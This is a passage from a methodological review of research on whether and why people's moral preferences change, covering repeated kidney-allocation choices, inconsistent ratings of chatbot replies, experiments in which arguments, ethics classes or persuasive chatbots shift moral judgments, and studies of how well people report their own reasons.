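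| Session | Life-years | Dependents | Crimes | Model entropy | Model shift so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.12 |

In session 2 this person relies more on life-years, so entropy falls. In session 3 they return to their original preferences, but model shift doubles because it adds up the changes between sessions rather than measuring the difference from session 1.

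### What the study found

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two easiest pairs. As in the earlier study, Keswani and colleagues measured how difficult a pair was for each participant by the gap between the two patients' fitted scores. Participants were less consistent on pairs with smaller gaps. Those with higher model entropy and those who took longer to answer were also less consistent.

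Models from different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were (rank correlation −0.12, p < 0.001). The paper describes this correlation as positive in one sentence, evidently by mistake, since the coefficient is negative and the plot shows a decline.

The researchers then split participants into four groups by whether they were above or below the median in response stability and in model stability. They proposed a mechanism of change for each group.

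| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over the sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Entropy starts low and falls (r = −0.23) | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Entropy starts higher and falls (r = −0.19) | The same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Entropy stays fairly high (r = −0.08, not significant) | Little change of preference; using many features may make answers less stable |
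| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Entropy is highest and stays high; model shift rises (r = 0.74) | Large changes in how much each feature matters, or more random answers |

Models trained on the last group's answers also predicted new answers least accurately.

Keswani and colleagues argue that response instability is more than random noise, because it is associated with difficulty, the number of features people use, and the time they take. We can test that argument by asking what the same measures would show for someone whose preferences never changed.

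### A person whose preferences stay fixed

Suppose the woman's weights are constant and give her an 85 percent chance of choosing A each time she sees a certain pair. Over ten presentations she chooses A 8.5 times on average, so her response instability is about 15 percent. That is well inside the range the study found, even though her weights stayed the same.

Chance alone would also make people exactly like her look different from one another. About 20 percent would choose A all ten times and appear perfectly stable, while about 18 percent would choose it seven times or fewer and show an instability of 30 percent or more. Averaging over six pairs reduces this spread but doesn't remove it, so some people still fall above or below the median by chance.

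The measure also depends on how many answers each person gives. A person who tosses a coin every time has a true instability of 50 percent. But one side usually comes up more often than the other, and the measure counts that side as the usual answer, so the coin-tosser's average score is 38 percent over ten presentations and 34 percent over six. People who attended fewer sessions therefore look slightly more consistent than equally erratic people who attended all five.

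Fixed preferences with choice noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model, would produce a link between instability and difficulty, because the noise has the most effect when the patients are closely matched. The link is therefore good evidence against noise unrelated to the patients, such as random clicking, but not against the choice noise in this model.

Part of the link between difficulty and inconsistency may also come from how Keswani and colleagues measure difficulty. Small weights and a high temperature have the same effect on choices, so a person with noisy answers receives small fitted weights. All of that person's score gaps then shrink, and every pair counts as difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each participant's weights to the same overall length before calculating the gaps, and they still found the link. Close calls therefore seem to make people less consistent,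 but they would do so even if people's preferences were fixed.

Slower answers on close calls fit fixed preferences as well, although they also fit real deliberation that leads to a new view.

Response stability does not reflect the order of a person's answers. One person might choose A at both presentations in each of the first four sessions and B at both in the fifth. Another might choose B once in session 1 and once in session 4, and A every other time. Both score 0.8, although only the first looks like someone who switched from A to B.

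If preferences are fixed and the noise is constant, two answers given twenty minutes apart should differ as often as two given a week apart. For the woman with the 85 percent chance, both rates would be 25.5 percent. If preferences drift, answers should differ more often between sessions than within one. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so their data allow this comparison, but their stability scores pool all the answers. The comparison would also be imperfect, because people may remember their answer from earlier in a session and repeat it.

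### How much session models disagree by chance

Fitting a separate model to each session adds another source of disagreement. Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so two sessions would give somewhat different estimates even for a person who had not changed.

Boerstler and colleagues measured part of this effect by simulating participants who followed a strict rule without error. In Study Two, for instance, the simulated participants gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer. They considered elderly dependents only if the waiting times were equal, then life-years, and so on. The researchers applied the rule to the pairs that real participants had seen and fitted a model to each session. The table shows how often the random forest models, a flexible type, agreed on all possible pairs.

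| Whose models | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| One simulated person with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| One real person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different real people, all sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Models fitted to simulated participants who followed a fixed rule disagreed on more than 11 percent of pairs, over half the disagreement the researchers found for real people. The researchers took the difference of seven to nine percentage points as evidence that people change how they decide. But the simulated participants always answered consistently, while real people are inconsistent on close calls, and inconsistent answers make the fitted weights less accurate. A fairer benchmark would be a simulated person who keeps the same weights but answers as inconsistently as a real one.

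We can roughly estimate how much this matters in the larger study by assuming that the differences between patients on the eight features are independent, normally distributed, and measured on a common scale. If the woman's weights never change and she chooses the higher-scoring patient 84 percent of the time, the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression implies that the models from two of her sessions agree on about 86 percent of pairs, a model stability of about 0.71. If her answers are noisier, so that she chooses the higher-scoring patient 78 percent of the time, agreement falls to about 82 percent and model stability to about 0.63. The formula is only approximate with so few answers, but it shows that noise lowers both response stability and model stability. That could explain much of the correlation of 0.65 that Keswani and colleagues found between them, and the large numbers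 of people who were stable on both measures or unstable on both.

The bottom row of the table also needs careful reading. Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with others. But they fitted the models in that row to all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while they fitted each model of one person on a single day to about 60. Models based on fewer answers contain more sampling error, so the comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

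Sampling error affects model entropy too. A fitted model gives some weight to features that a person ignores, because 60 answers cannot show that the weight is exactly zero. Under the assumptions above, someone who relies on a single feature and follows it 84 percent of the time has a true entropy of 0 but a fitted entropy of roughly 1.4. Noisier answers raise the fitted entropy further. The two groups with unstable answers may therefore have high entropy because they weigh many features, or only because their answers are noisy.

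The rise in model shift is weaker evidence still. Model shift is a running total of squared changes, so it can only go up. It would climb steadily even if preferences were fixed, because each session has new sampling error. The researchers also chose this group partly because its session models disagreed, so large changes in the fitted importances are unsurprising. The 0.74 correlation between model shift and session number is compatible with people reweighting the features, but the same kind of correlation would appear if they had not.

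To divide people into a stable and an unstable half, the researchers added up each person's model stability between consecutive sessions. Someone with five sessions has four such figures to add, while someone with three has only two. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers made these totals comparable. If they left out the missing terms, people with fewer sessions would tend to be placed in the unstable half.

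Keswani and colleagues do not report a simulation of people with fixed weights and realistic noise, so they have not ruled out that fixed weights and noise could explain the changed answers, the link with difficulty or much of the difference between the groups. They could still run this simulation with their existing data by fitting one set of weights to all of a participant's sessions together, generating new answers from those weights, and analyzing those answers in the same way as the real ones. Any pattern that appeared just as strongly in the artificial data would not be evidence that the weights had changed.

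### Trends that fixed preferences do not explain

The decline in model agreement as sessions get further apart is harder to reconcile with fixed preferences. Sampling error makes any two sessions disagree, but it should affect sessions eight days apart no more than sessions two days apart. A steady increase in noise wouldn't easily produce the decline either. The fifth session would be noisier than the first, but comparing the two would involve about as much noise as comparing neighbouring sessions does on average.

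The decline is small, however. A rank correlation of −0.12 means that the time between sessions accounts for about 1.4 percent of the variation in the ranks of model stability. Each person contributes up to ten pairs of sessions, so the observations are not independent, and a p-value calculated as if they were would be too low. Only people who kept coming back could contribute the longest gaps. If they were more or less consistent than the others, the pooled data could show a decline even if no individual had changed. Comparing short and long gaps within the same people would remove this last problem.

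If the decline holds up, the way people chose was changing over the days of the study. Their values may have changed, but the weights would also shift if people formed a new belief about what transplants achieve or increasingly skipped certain lines.

Falling entropy is the other trend that constant preferences and constant noise would not produce. Participants with stable answers came to depend more on their most important feature. Keswani and colleagues think these participants could either have been tired and saving effort or have been settling on a simpler approach, but say they cannot tell which from their data.

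Suppose the woman considers dependents, life-years and crimes in the first session but only life-years in the last. She may be saving effort and still believe that dependents and crimes matter, or she may have concluded that a kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most life-years. Her choices, her fitted weights and the fall in her entropy could be the same in both cases.

Ordinary tiredness is a slightly awkward explanation for a trend across sessions, because participants had about two days between sessions, long enough to recover. Its effect should be clearest towards the end of each session and mostly gone at the start of the next. Boredom with the whole exercise, however, could build up from session to session and lead to the same short cuts.

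A third possibility is that participants became more consistent with practice. Because noise inflates fitted entropy, greater consistency would lower it even if the relative importance of every feature to them stayed the same. They would have become better at applying a view they already had, without changing their values or the number of features they considered.

### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

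Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in data about language models and tried to sort inconsistent answers by their cause. They argue that developers should find out whether people's answers are preferences at all before training models on them, and they divide answers into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter but responds because the task demands it.
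- A *constructed preference* is, as before, one that a person forms while answering.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or a reply that the person didn't read.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, though it may not yet be firm.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from research on public opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they had given earlier.

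They applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from language models. In 136 of 683 candidate pairs of ratings, one person had scored very similar exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They then kept only the pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, which left 44. The two scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

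| Type of content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but not yet firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

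The most striking non-attitude came from someone who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In one of the constructed preferences, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person saw the reply as balanced one time and evasive the other. The only genuine preference came from someone who gave scores of 63 and 85 to a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

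The percentages describe only answers that changed by at least 15 points, so they do not mean that 57 percent of all ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes or that only 2 percent are genuine. The researchers themselves consider consistency over time a mark of a genuine preference, and they removed the consistent answers before classifying the rest.

The classification also rests on the researchers' judgment. They coded each case themselves for the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, how many standards might apply, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about it. They combined these judgments into a verdict without a fixed formula. They did not ask the people who gave the ratings, and they report no check by independent coders. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable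 constructed preference may produce identical scores.

This makes the strong relationship between content and category less informative about whether the categories capture real distinctions, as Ghafouri and colleagues take it to show. They labelled inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about a greeting. The 57 percent therefore largely reflects how many of the 44 exchanges were greetings or simple factual questions. Only four cases involved contested values, far too few to estimate how often people change their moral views or to explain why.

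Exchanges that the researchers treated as identical may also have seemed different to the person scoring them. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but they do not list the earlier conversation among their matching steps. A person might reasonably score the same polite reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" differently depending on whether the advice was good or bad.

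For moral preferences, the most serious gap is that no category covers people who changed their minds for a reason. Suppose the person who gave the neutral reply about Kanye West a score of 87 later gave it 54 because they had concluded that chatbots should take a position on public figures. If they still held that view a month later, they would have revised their standards. But the dataset would contain the same two scores, and the researchers would have had the same grounds for calling the change a constructed preference.

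## Experiments in which the cause of a moral change is known

In the repeated-choice studies, researchers had to guess why answers changed. In an experiment, they present a possible cause, such as an argument, to a randomly chosen group and withhold it from the other participants. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, including their values, their attention and the noise in their answers. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the argument caused the difference.

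Suppose 200 people share the woman's original weights and judge her pair of kidney patients on Monday and again on Thursday. On Wednesday, a random half read an article arguing that the courts have already punished B, and it convinces all of them to stop counting convictions. By the earlier arithmetic, an average of 41 of the 100 readers will switch from A to B, as will 24 of the 100 people who read nothing. Noise alone causes the switches in the second group, so the researchers can attribute 17 of the readers' 41 switches to the article. Without that group, they couldn't tell how many of the 41 the article caused.

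### One awkward case

*A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) tested whether a single case can weaken people's belief in a moral principle. The principle, which most people strongly endorse, was that in matters of life and death one should do whatever it takes to save the most lives. The case was the Transplant dilemma, in which harvesting one person's organs would save five dying patients, and almost everyone finds this wrong.

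Online participants judged six short stories. For a random group the last one was Transplant, and for the others it was a story with no moral content. They then rated the principle on a slider without numbers, which made it hard to remember the exact answer, and rated it again about six hours later. The Transplant group agreed with the principle less, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 in the evening. (Psychologists call a difference in standard deviations Cohen's d, and conventionally treat 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.)

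In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only in the evening, so they had no earlier rating to repeat. A randomly chosen member of the control group still gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the Transplant group 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the dilemma had no effect.

Most participants did not return for the second part, so Horne and colleagues had evening data from only 67 of 195 people in the first experiment and 117 of 373 in the second. People who returned and people who did not had given similar first ratings, but the researchers could not check this for those who rated the principle only in the evening.

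The dilemma may also have changed how people understood the principle. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have counted killing an innocent person among the "means". Someone who realised after reading Transplant that the principle covered such killings would lower their rating without having changed their view of them. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the researchers inferred a change of mind from the difference between the groups rather than observing one in any participant.

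### Lessons and experience

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, studied both what students said and what they bought. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat-ethics group and 29 percent of the charity group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Among the 495 students whose campus food receipts the researchers obtained, the share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, which covered an early presentation of the results, meat-eating showed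 no sign of returning to its earlier level over two months of monitoring.

The comparison shows that the lesson as a whole had an effect, but not which part caused it. In Scientific American, Schwitzgebel wrote that he suspected social influence mattered most, since classmates or teaching assistants may have mentioned that they were vegetarian. He ranked the video second and the argument last, while Cokelet and Singer thought that reason might have played a bigger role. A student convinced by the argument may have made a moral revision, while one who wanted to fit in had not, but their receipts could be identical. In a follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read and discuss an argument for vegetarianism and also showed half of them factory-farm footage. This design can isolate the effect of the footage, but it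 cannot separate the effect of the argument from the influence of other students.

Researchers can also measure possible mechanisms directly. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner et al., 2023) surveyed 137 students in a moral philosophy course and 62 students outside it at the start and end of a semester. The students judged controversies such as abortion and the death penalty, and rated how much each judgment relied on deliberation and how much on intuition or emotion. On a seven-point scale, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points further than the other students' views. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more. Those who came to rely more on deliberation became more confident but did not change their views more.

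Students chose the course themselves, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, although their initial views and thinking styles were similar. The fall in reliance on intuition explains little of the course's average effect of 0.26 points. The course lowered reliance on intuition by 0.23 points relative to the control group, and a one-point fall went with only 0.04 points of extra change. Multiplying the two, a simple calculation, gives about 0.01 points. The link was stronger among students who had relied heavily on intuition at first.

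Researchers can give people experience instead of arguments. Maier, Cheung and Lieder gave participants a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one action and weighing costs and benefits favoured another, and showed them how each decision turned out. Decisions based on costs and benefits ended well in one group, while decisions based on rules ended well in the other. Participants moved towards whichever approach had worked for them. Their values may have changed, or only their beliefs about what tends to happen when people follow each approach.

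### Chatbots that argue for a moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One reasoned from moral rules (deontology) and the other from overall well-being (utilitarianism). The researchers measured both outlooks with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act brings enough benefit that the outlooks conflict. In the other ten it brings too little, so both outlooks reject it. The standard formulas are:

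utilitarian score U = share of acts rejected when the outlooks agree − share rejected when they conflict

deontological score D = share rejected when they conflict / (1 − U)

A person who rejects nine of ten acts when the outlooks agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.83. If the person later rejects seven of ten when the outlooks conflict, U falls to 0.2 and D rises to 0.88. Both scores are calculated only from the person's answers, so they summarise the choices but do not show the reasoning behind them.

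In the first study, participants judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a randomly assigned chatbot before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed data from 124. Of the 36 excluded, 34 had not finished the study. The table shows the difference between the two chatbot groups, measured in standard deviations.

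| Outlook | Before the chats | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Each group scored higher on its chatbot's moral outlook. Lyu and colleagues call the decay in this effect slight, although the difference in deontological scores shrank by about two-fifths. They conclude that participants internalised the arguments. But the final test repeated the dilemmas that participants had discussed, so participants might have remembered their conclusions about each case without adopting a general outlook.

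The first study had no group without a chatbot, so it measured only the difference between the two chatbots' effects. A second study, of 274 Americans, included such a group. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and did not significantly change deontological scores.

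Participants then rated 11 proposed policies. In the researchers' analysis, the deontological chatbot raised deontological scores, which reduced support for nearly all the policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with a deontological outlook avoid endorsing anything that might be wrong. Random assignment doesn't establish that the higher scores reduced support, because the researchers assigned the chatbots, not the scores. The chatbot argued against one harmful act after another, which may also have made people more likely to reject the policies that followed.

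### Short chats about everyday wrongs

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, participants spent five minutes with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgment without telling them. After the other four, they chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. They then rated each wrong again, and 47 of them did so a third time about two weeks later.

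When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 at the follow-up, though only 26 people contributed to these averages. Average ratings barely changed after neutral chats. The difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as strengthening over time.

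The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, choosing at random only when it was exactly 5. Because ratings contain noise, unusually high or low ones tend to be followed by ones closer to the average, even if nobody intervenes. This effect, called regression to the mean, would have moved ratings in the same direction as the chatbot was pushing them.

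The study's main index can count this drift as persuasion. Suppose ratings of 8 and 2 drift to 7 and 3 after both persuasive and neutral chats. The index expresses each change as a share of the first rating, then averages the two. After persuasive chats, it counts both changes as positive because they are in the intended direction, so the average of 1/8 and 1/2 is 0.31. After neutral chats, it counts the fall as negative, so the average of −1/8 and 1/2 is 0.19. The persuasive chats look more effective although the ratings moved identically.

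Teng and colleagues therefore also compared persuaded ratings with neutral ones that had started on the same side of 5. Immediately after the chats, only the persuaded ratings had moved, which is good evidence of a short-term effect. Over the next two weeks, the neutral ratings that had started high fell, while the persuaded ones held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but the fall also narrowed the gap between the two. They do not report a test of the change from the first rating to the last in this comparison, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain.

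The neutral chats were also about a different topic from the persuasive ones. Thinking about the manager and his relative for five minutes might have moderated people's ratings without any persuasion.

### Chatbots told not to persuade

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested chatbots instructed to help people think without recommending anything. In a single session, 200 US adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas in which someone's own interests conflicted with their obligations to others. Before advising on the second dilemma, three groups of 50 discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a fourth group read a fixed AI-written list of considerations. After each piece of advice, participants completed a questionnaire about their values, which the researchers used to calculate how much importance participants gave to personal goals, such as achievement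 and independence, relative to social ones.

Right after the conversations, the chatbot groups had moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal goals than the readers, on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points. Half the participants finished the whole session in under 29 minutes, so the shift faded quickly. The gap closed because scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the readers' scores rose by 0.11.

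The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading. Rahman and colleagues point out that the extra time for reflection could have caused some or all of the shift.

### Why some changes lasted longer

| Study | Last measurement | What people answered or did then | Difference at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne and colleagues | About 6 hours | Rated the principle, without the dilemma | d = 0.59 (Experiment 1) |
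| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | Up to two months | Bought food as usual | 45% of purchases contained meat after the lesson, compared with 52% in the charity group |
| Lyu and colleagues | Two weeks | Judged the dilemmas they had discussed | d = 0.53 and 0.73 |
| Teng and colleagues | About two weeks | Rated the wrongs they had discussed | Uncertain because of regression to the mean |
| Rahman and colleagues | Next task in the same session | Considered a new dilemma and rated new questionnaire items | Near zero |

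The study with the shortest interval found the least persistence, so time alone does not explain the differences. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues used chatbots that argued for a position, then tested people on the cases they had discussed, so participants could repeat a verdict they remembered. Rahman and colleagues used chatbots that had no position to argue for, and a lasting effect would have had to carry over to an unfamiliar dilemma and different questions. They also measured general priorities instead of verdicts. They think a conversation can briefly bring some values to mind without changing how a person ranks them in the longer term.

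The studies differed in all these ways at once, so they cannot show which difference mattered. It would help to have a persuasive chatbot discuss some cases with people, then test them on both those cases and new ones. Remembered verdicts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the meat lesson affected ordinary purchases and the Transplant dilemma affected people's views on a general principle.

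How long a change lasts is also an imperfect sign of whether it was a moral revision. People can keep a view for two weeks because they remember the conclusion or never reconsider it, and someone who sincerely revises a view can revise it again the next day. None of the three chatbot studies asked participants whether they still endorsed the change after learning what the researchers had been testing.

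### Change caused by choosing

Asking people to choose may change what they prefer. In 1956 Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two as a gift, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists took this as evidence that people justify a choice to themselves after making it.

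Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that Brehm's design would show such a change even if preferences were fixed, because a choice reveals something that the first ratings did not. Suppose 100 people rate how strong a claim each of two patients has to a kidney, and all of them give both patients a 5. These ratings contain errors. Half of the people really value A's claim at 6 and B's at 4, and the other half the reverse. They then choose, and 80 percent pick the patient they really favour. When they rate the patients again, their new errors cancel out on average, so the average ratings are:

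chosen patient: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6

rejected patient: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4

There is now a gap of 1.2 points between the chosen and rejected patients, although nobody's view has changed. The choices sorted people by preferences that their first ratings did not show.

To solve this, Chen and Risen had a second group rate twice before choosing. That group's choice comes too late to affect either rating, but in the example the group would still show the same 1.2-point gap. If choosing raised the chosen patient's rating by 0.3 and lowered the other's by 0.3, the group that chose between the two ratings would show a gap of 1.8, and only the additional 0.6 would be an effect of choosing. When Chen and Risen ran such a comparison, the group that chose last did show a gap, which confirmed that the classic design exaggerates the effect of choosing.

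Later experiments suggest that some of the effect is real. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people make what they believed were blind choices between holiday destinations. Such a choice cannot reveal a preference, but people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. This did not happen when a computer picked for them. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled the results of experiments that avoided the problem Chen and Risen identified and still found an effect. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from the wider literature that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences are already weak or uncertain.

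Choosing a holiday is not a moral dilemma, but people may also have weak preferences in a hard choice between two kidney patients. If choosing A on Monday made the woman favour A, she would be more likely to choose A again on Thursday, so this effect cannot directly explain her switch to B. But if she justified choosing A by B's convictions and came to give crimes more weight, she might answer differently about other patients. This might also have contributed to the trend in the kidney study, in which people with stable answers relied more and more on their most important feature.

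### Different causes behind the same answers

A person might say on Monday that it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and on Thursday that it is wrong. Several of the causes in these experiments could produce this change. In each case the researchers recorded something that a log of the person's choices would leave out.

| What happened between the two answers | What the researchers recorded besides choices |
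|---|---|
| She read a counterexample to saving the most lives | Which stories she read, and her agreement with the principle |
| Her classmates or an argument influenced her in an ethics lesson | Which lesson she attended, her attitudes on a questionnaire, and her purchases |
| She saw earlier decisions to sacrifice someone turn out badly | The outcomes she saw |
| A chatbot argued for moral rules | Which chatbot she talked to, and what it said |
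| A conversation brought different values to mind | Her answers about her values, the conversation, and her written advice |
| Nothing relevant, and her answer varied by chance | How often people in a comparison group changed their answers |

These records are still not enough to explain why a particular person changed. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' advice shared more words and ideas with their own chatbot conversation than with another participant's conversation about the same dilemma. But neither this overlap nor participants' opinions of the chatbot predicted whose values shifted.

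An average effect leaves the same uncertainty, as the kidney example shows. Of the 100 people who read the article, 41 switched from A to B. Without the article, 24 of the 100 would have switched. If the article never stopped anyone from switching, it caused 17 of the 41 switches, but the researchers cannot tell which 17. It might also have stopped some readers from switching. If it stopped all 24 who would otherwise have switched, it caused all 41 switches.

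The researchers also could not tell how many people the article had convinced. In the example it convinced everyone, including the 59 readers who did not switch from A to B, but the total would be the same if it had made just under half of the readers certain of B and had no effect on the rest.

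## How far people can report their reasons

The obvious way to find out which readers the article convinced is to ask them. If the woman says on Thursday that she chose B because the courts had already punished B's crimes, she has given a reason that her two choices didn't show. How much researchers can learn from her answer depends on how well people know their own reasons.

### Thinking aloud about kidneys

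Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. The interviewers first asked which features of a patient should count and which should not. They then showed each participant three pairs of patients and asked them to think out loud while choosing. In the first pair, each patient had the advantage on one of two features that the participant had just called relevant. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, where many people had changed their answers to these pairs. The interviewees were also split on them, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one pair and 12 in the other.

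People often counted the same feature for different reasons. Some took a long wait for a kidney as a sign of urgent need, some considered the years a patient had already suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve whoever had waited longest. A fitted model would give all of them a positive weight on waiting time, but they would respond differently to new facts. The interviewers had mentioned that patients live five to ten years on dialysis on average, so several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. News that dialysis had become much safer should matter to them, but not to someone who only wants to serve patients in the order they joined the list. If people describe their reasons correctly, answers like these can help separate beliefs from values, which choices alone could not do.

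Participants also described rules that an ordinary weighted sum cannot reproduce:

- One participant disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time because it was too small to matter.
- The same participant counted whether a patient had dependents but not how many, since "the suffering is enormous in both situations".
- Two thought that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.
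- One compared life-years first and looked at dependents only if the life-years were close.

Half of the participants used a threshold or something similar for at least one feature. Others added up points for each patient, which is closer to the usual model.

An answer may also change because the person applies a threshold. Suppose the woman ignores small differences, and A's two extra years of waiting are a borderline case. If she counts them on Monday but ignores them on Thursday, her chance of choosing A falls from 60 to about 52 percent, even though she follows the same rule on both days.

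During the interviews, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. Two changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that working hours should not count, then noticed while comparing two patients that they might indicate quality of life. The repeated-choice studies had no record of a change together with the person's reason for it. But the interviewers showed each pair only once, so these were changes of opinion about features, not different answers to the same question. The interviewers also didn't ask later whether participants stood by their new opinions, so we can't say whether any of the four made a moral revision. Asking for reasons may itself have prompted some of the changes.

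Four participants said they needed to know more about the patients and that the extra facts might change their choice. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who lack such facts may make different assumptions on different occasions. The woman might imagine toddlers on Monday and teenagers on Thursday without noticing that she had imagined anything.

In the interviews, most participants said they gave features weights, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. When asked how well five standard strategies described their thinking, many confused how they had chosen with how they thought a hospital should choose. The sample was small, entirely American and left-leaning on average, and each person judged only three pairs. Keswani and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not detect influences that participants did not mention. The study is therefore good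 evidence of the reasons and rules people can put into words, but it does not establish that those reasons produced their choices.

### Comparing reports with choices

Researchers can check a stated reason against the person's other answers. People who finished the five-session kidney study ranked the features, described their strategy, and scored each feature's influence on their choices from −3 to 3. These reports covered the task as a whole, and Keswani and colleagues measured how far they were from each feature's importance in the fitted models.

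People with stable answers gave scores that were furthest from the fitted importances, though the difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.05). Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but reported more as relevant. The groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings or written descriptions matched the models. All three tests compare groups of participants, so they do not show how accurate people were in general.

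The scale might explain the one difference. Suppose someone's choices depend 80 percent on life-years, 10 percent on dependents and 10 percent on waiting time. If she wants to acknowledge all three, the most lopsided scores she can give are 3, 1 and 1, which the researchers would convert to 60, 20 and 20 percent. She would seem to overstate the minor features even though she had no better option. People with noisy answers would have less of this problem, because noise makes their fitted importances more even. The result is therefore weak evidence that people with stable answers know themselves less well.

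Psychologists have doubted such reports for much longer. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts how they asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they described differences that did not exist. Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives an explanation they made up after the fact.

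Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can be much more accurate. Their participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported the weight they had given each one. On average, the reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, lowered the correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

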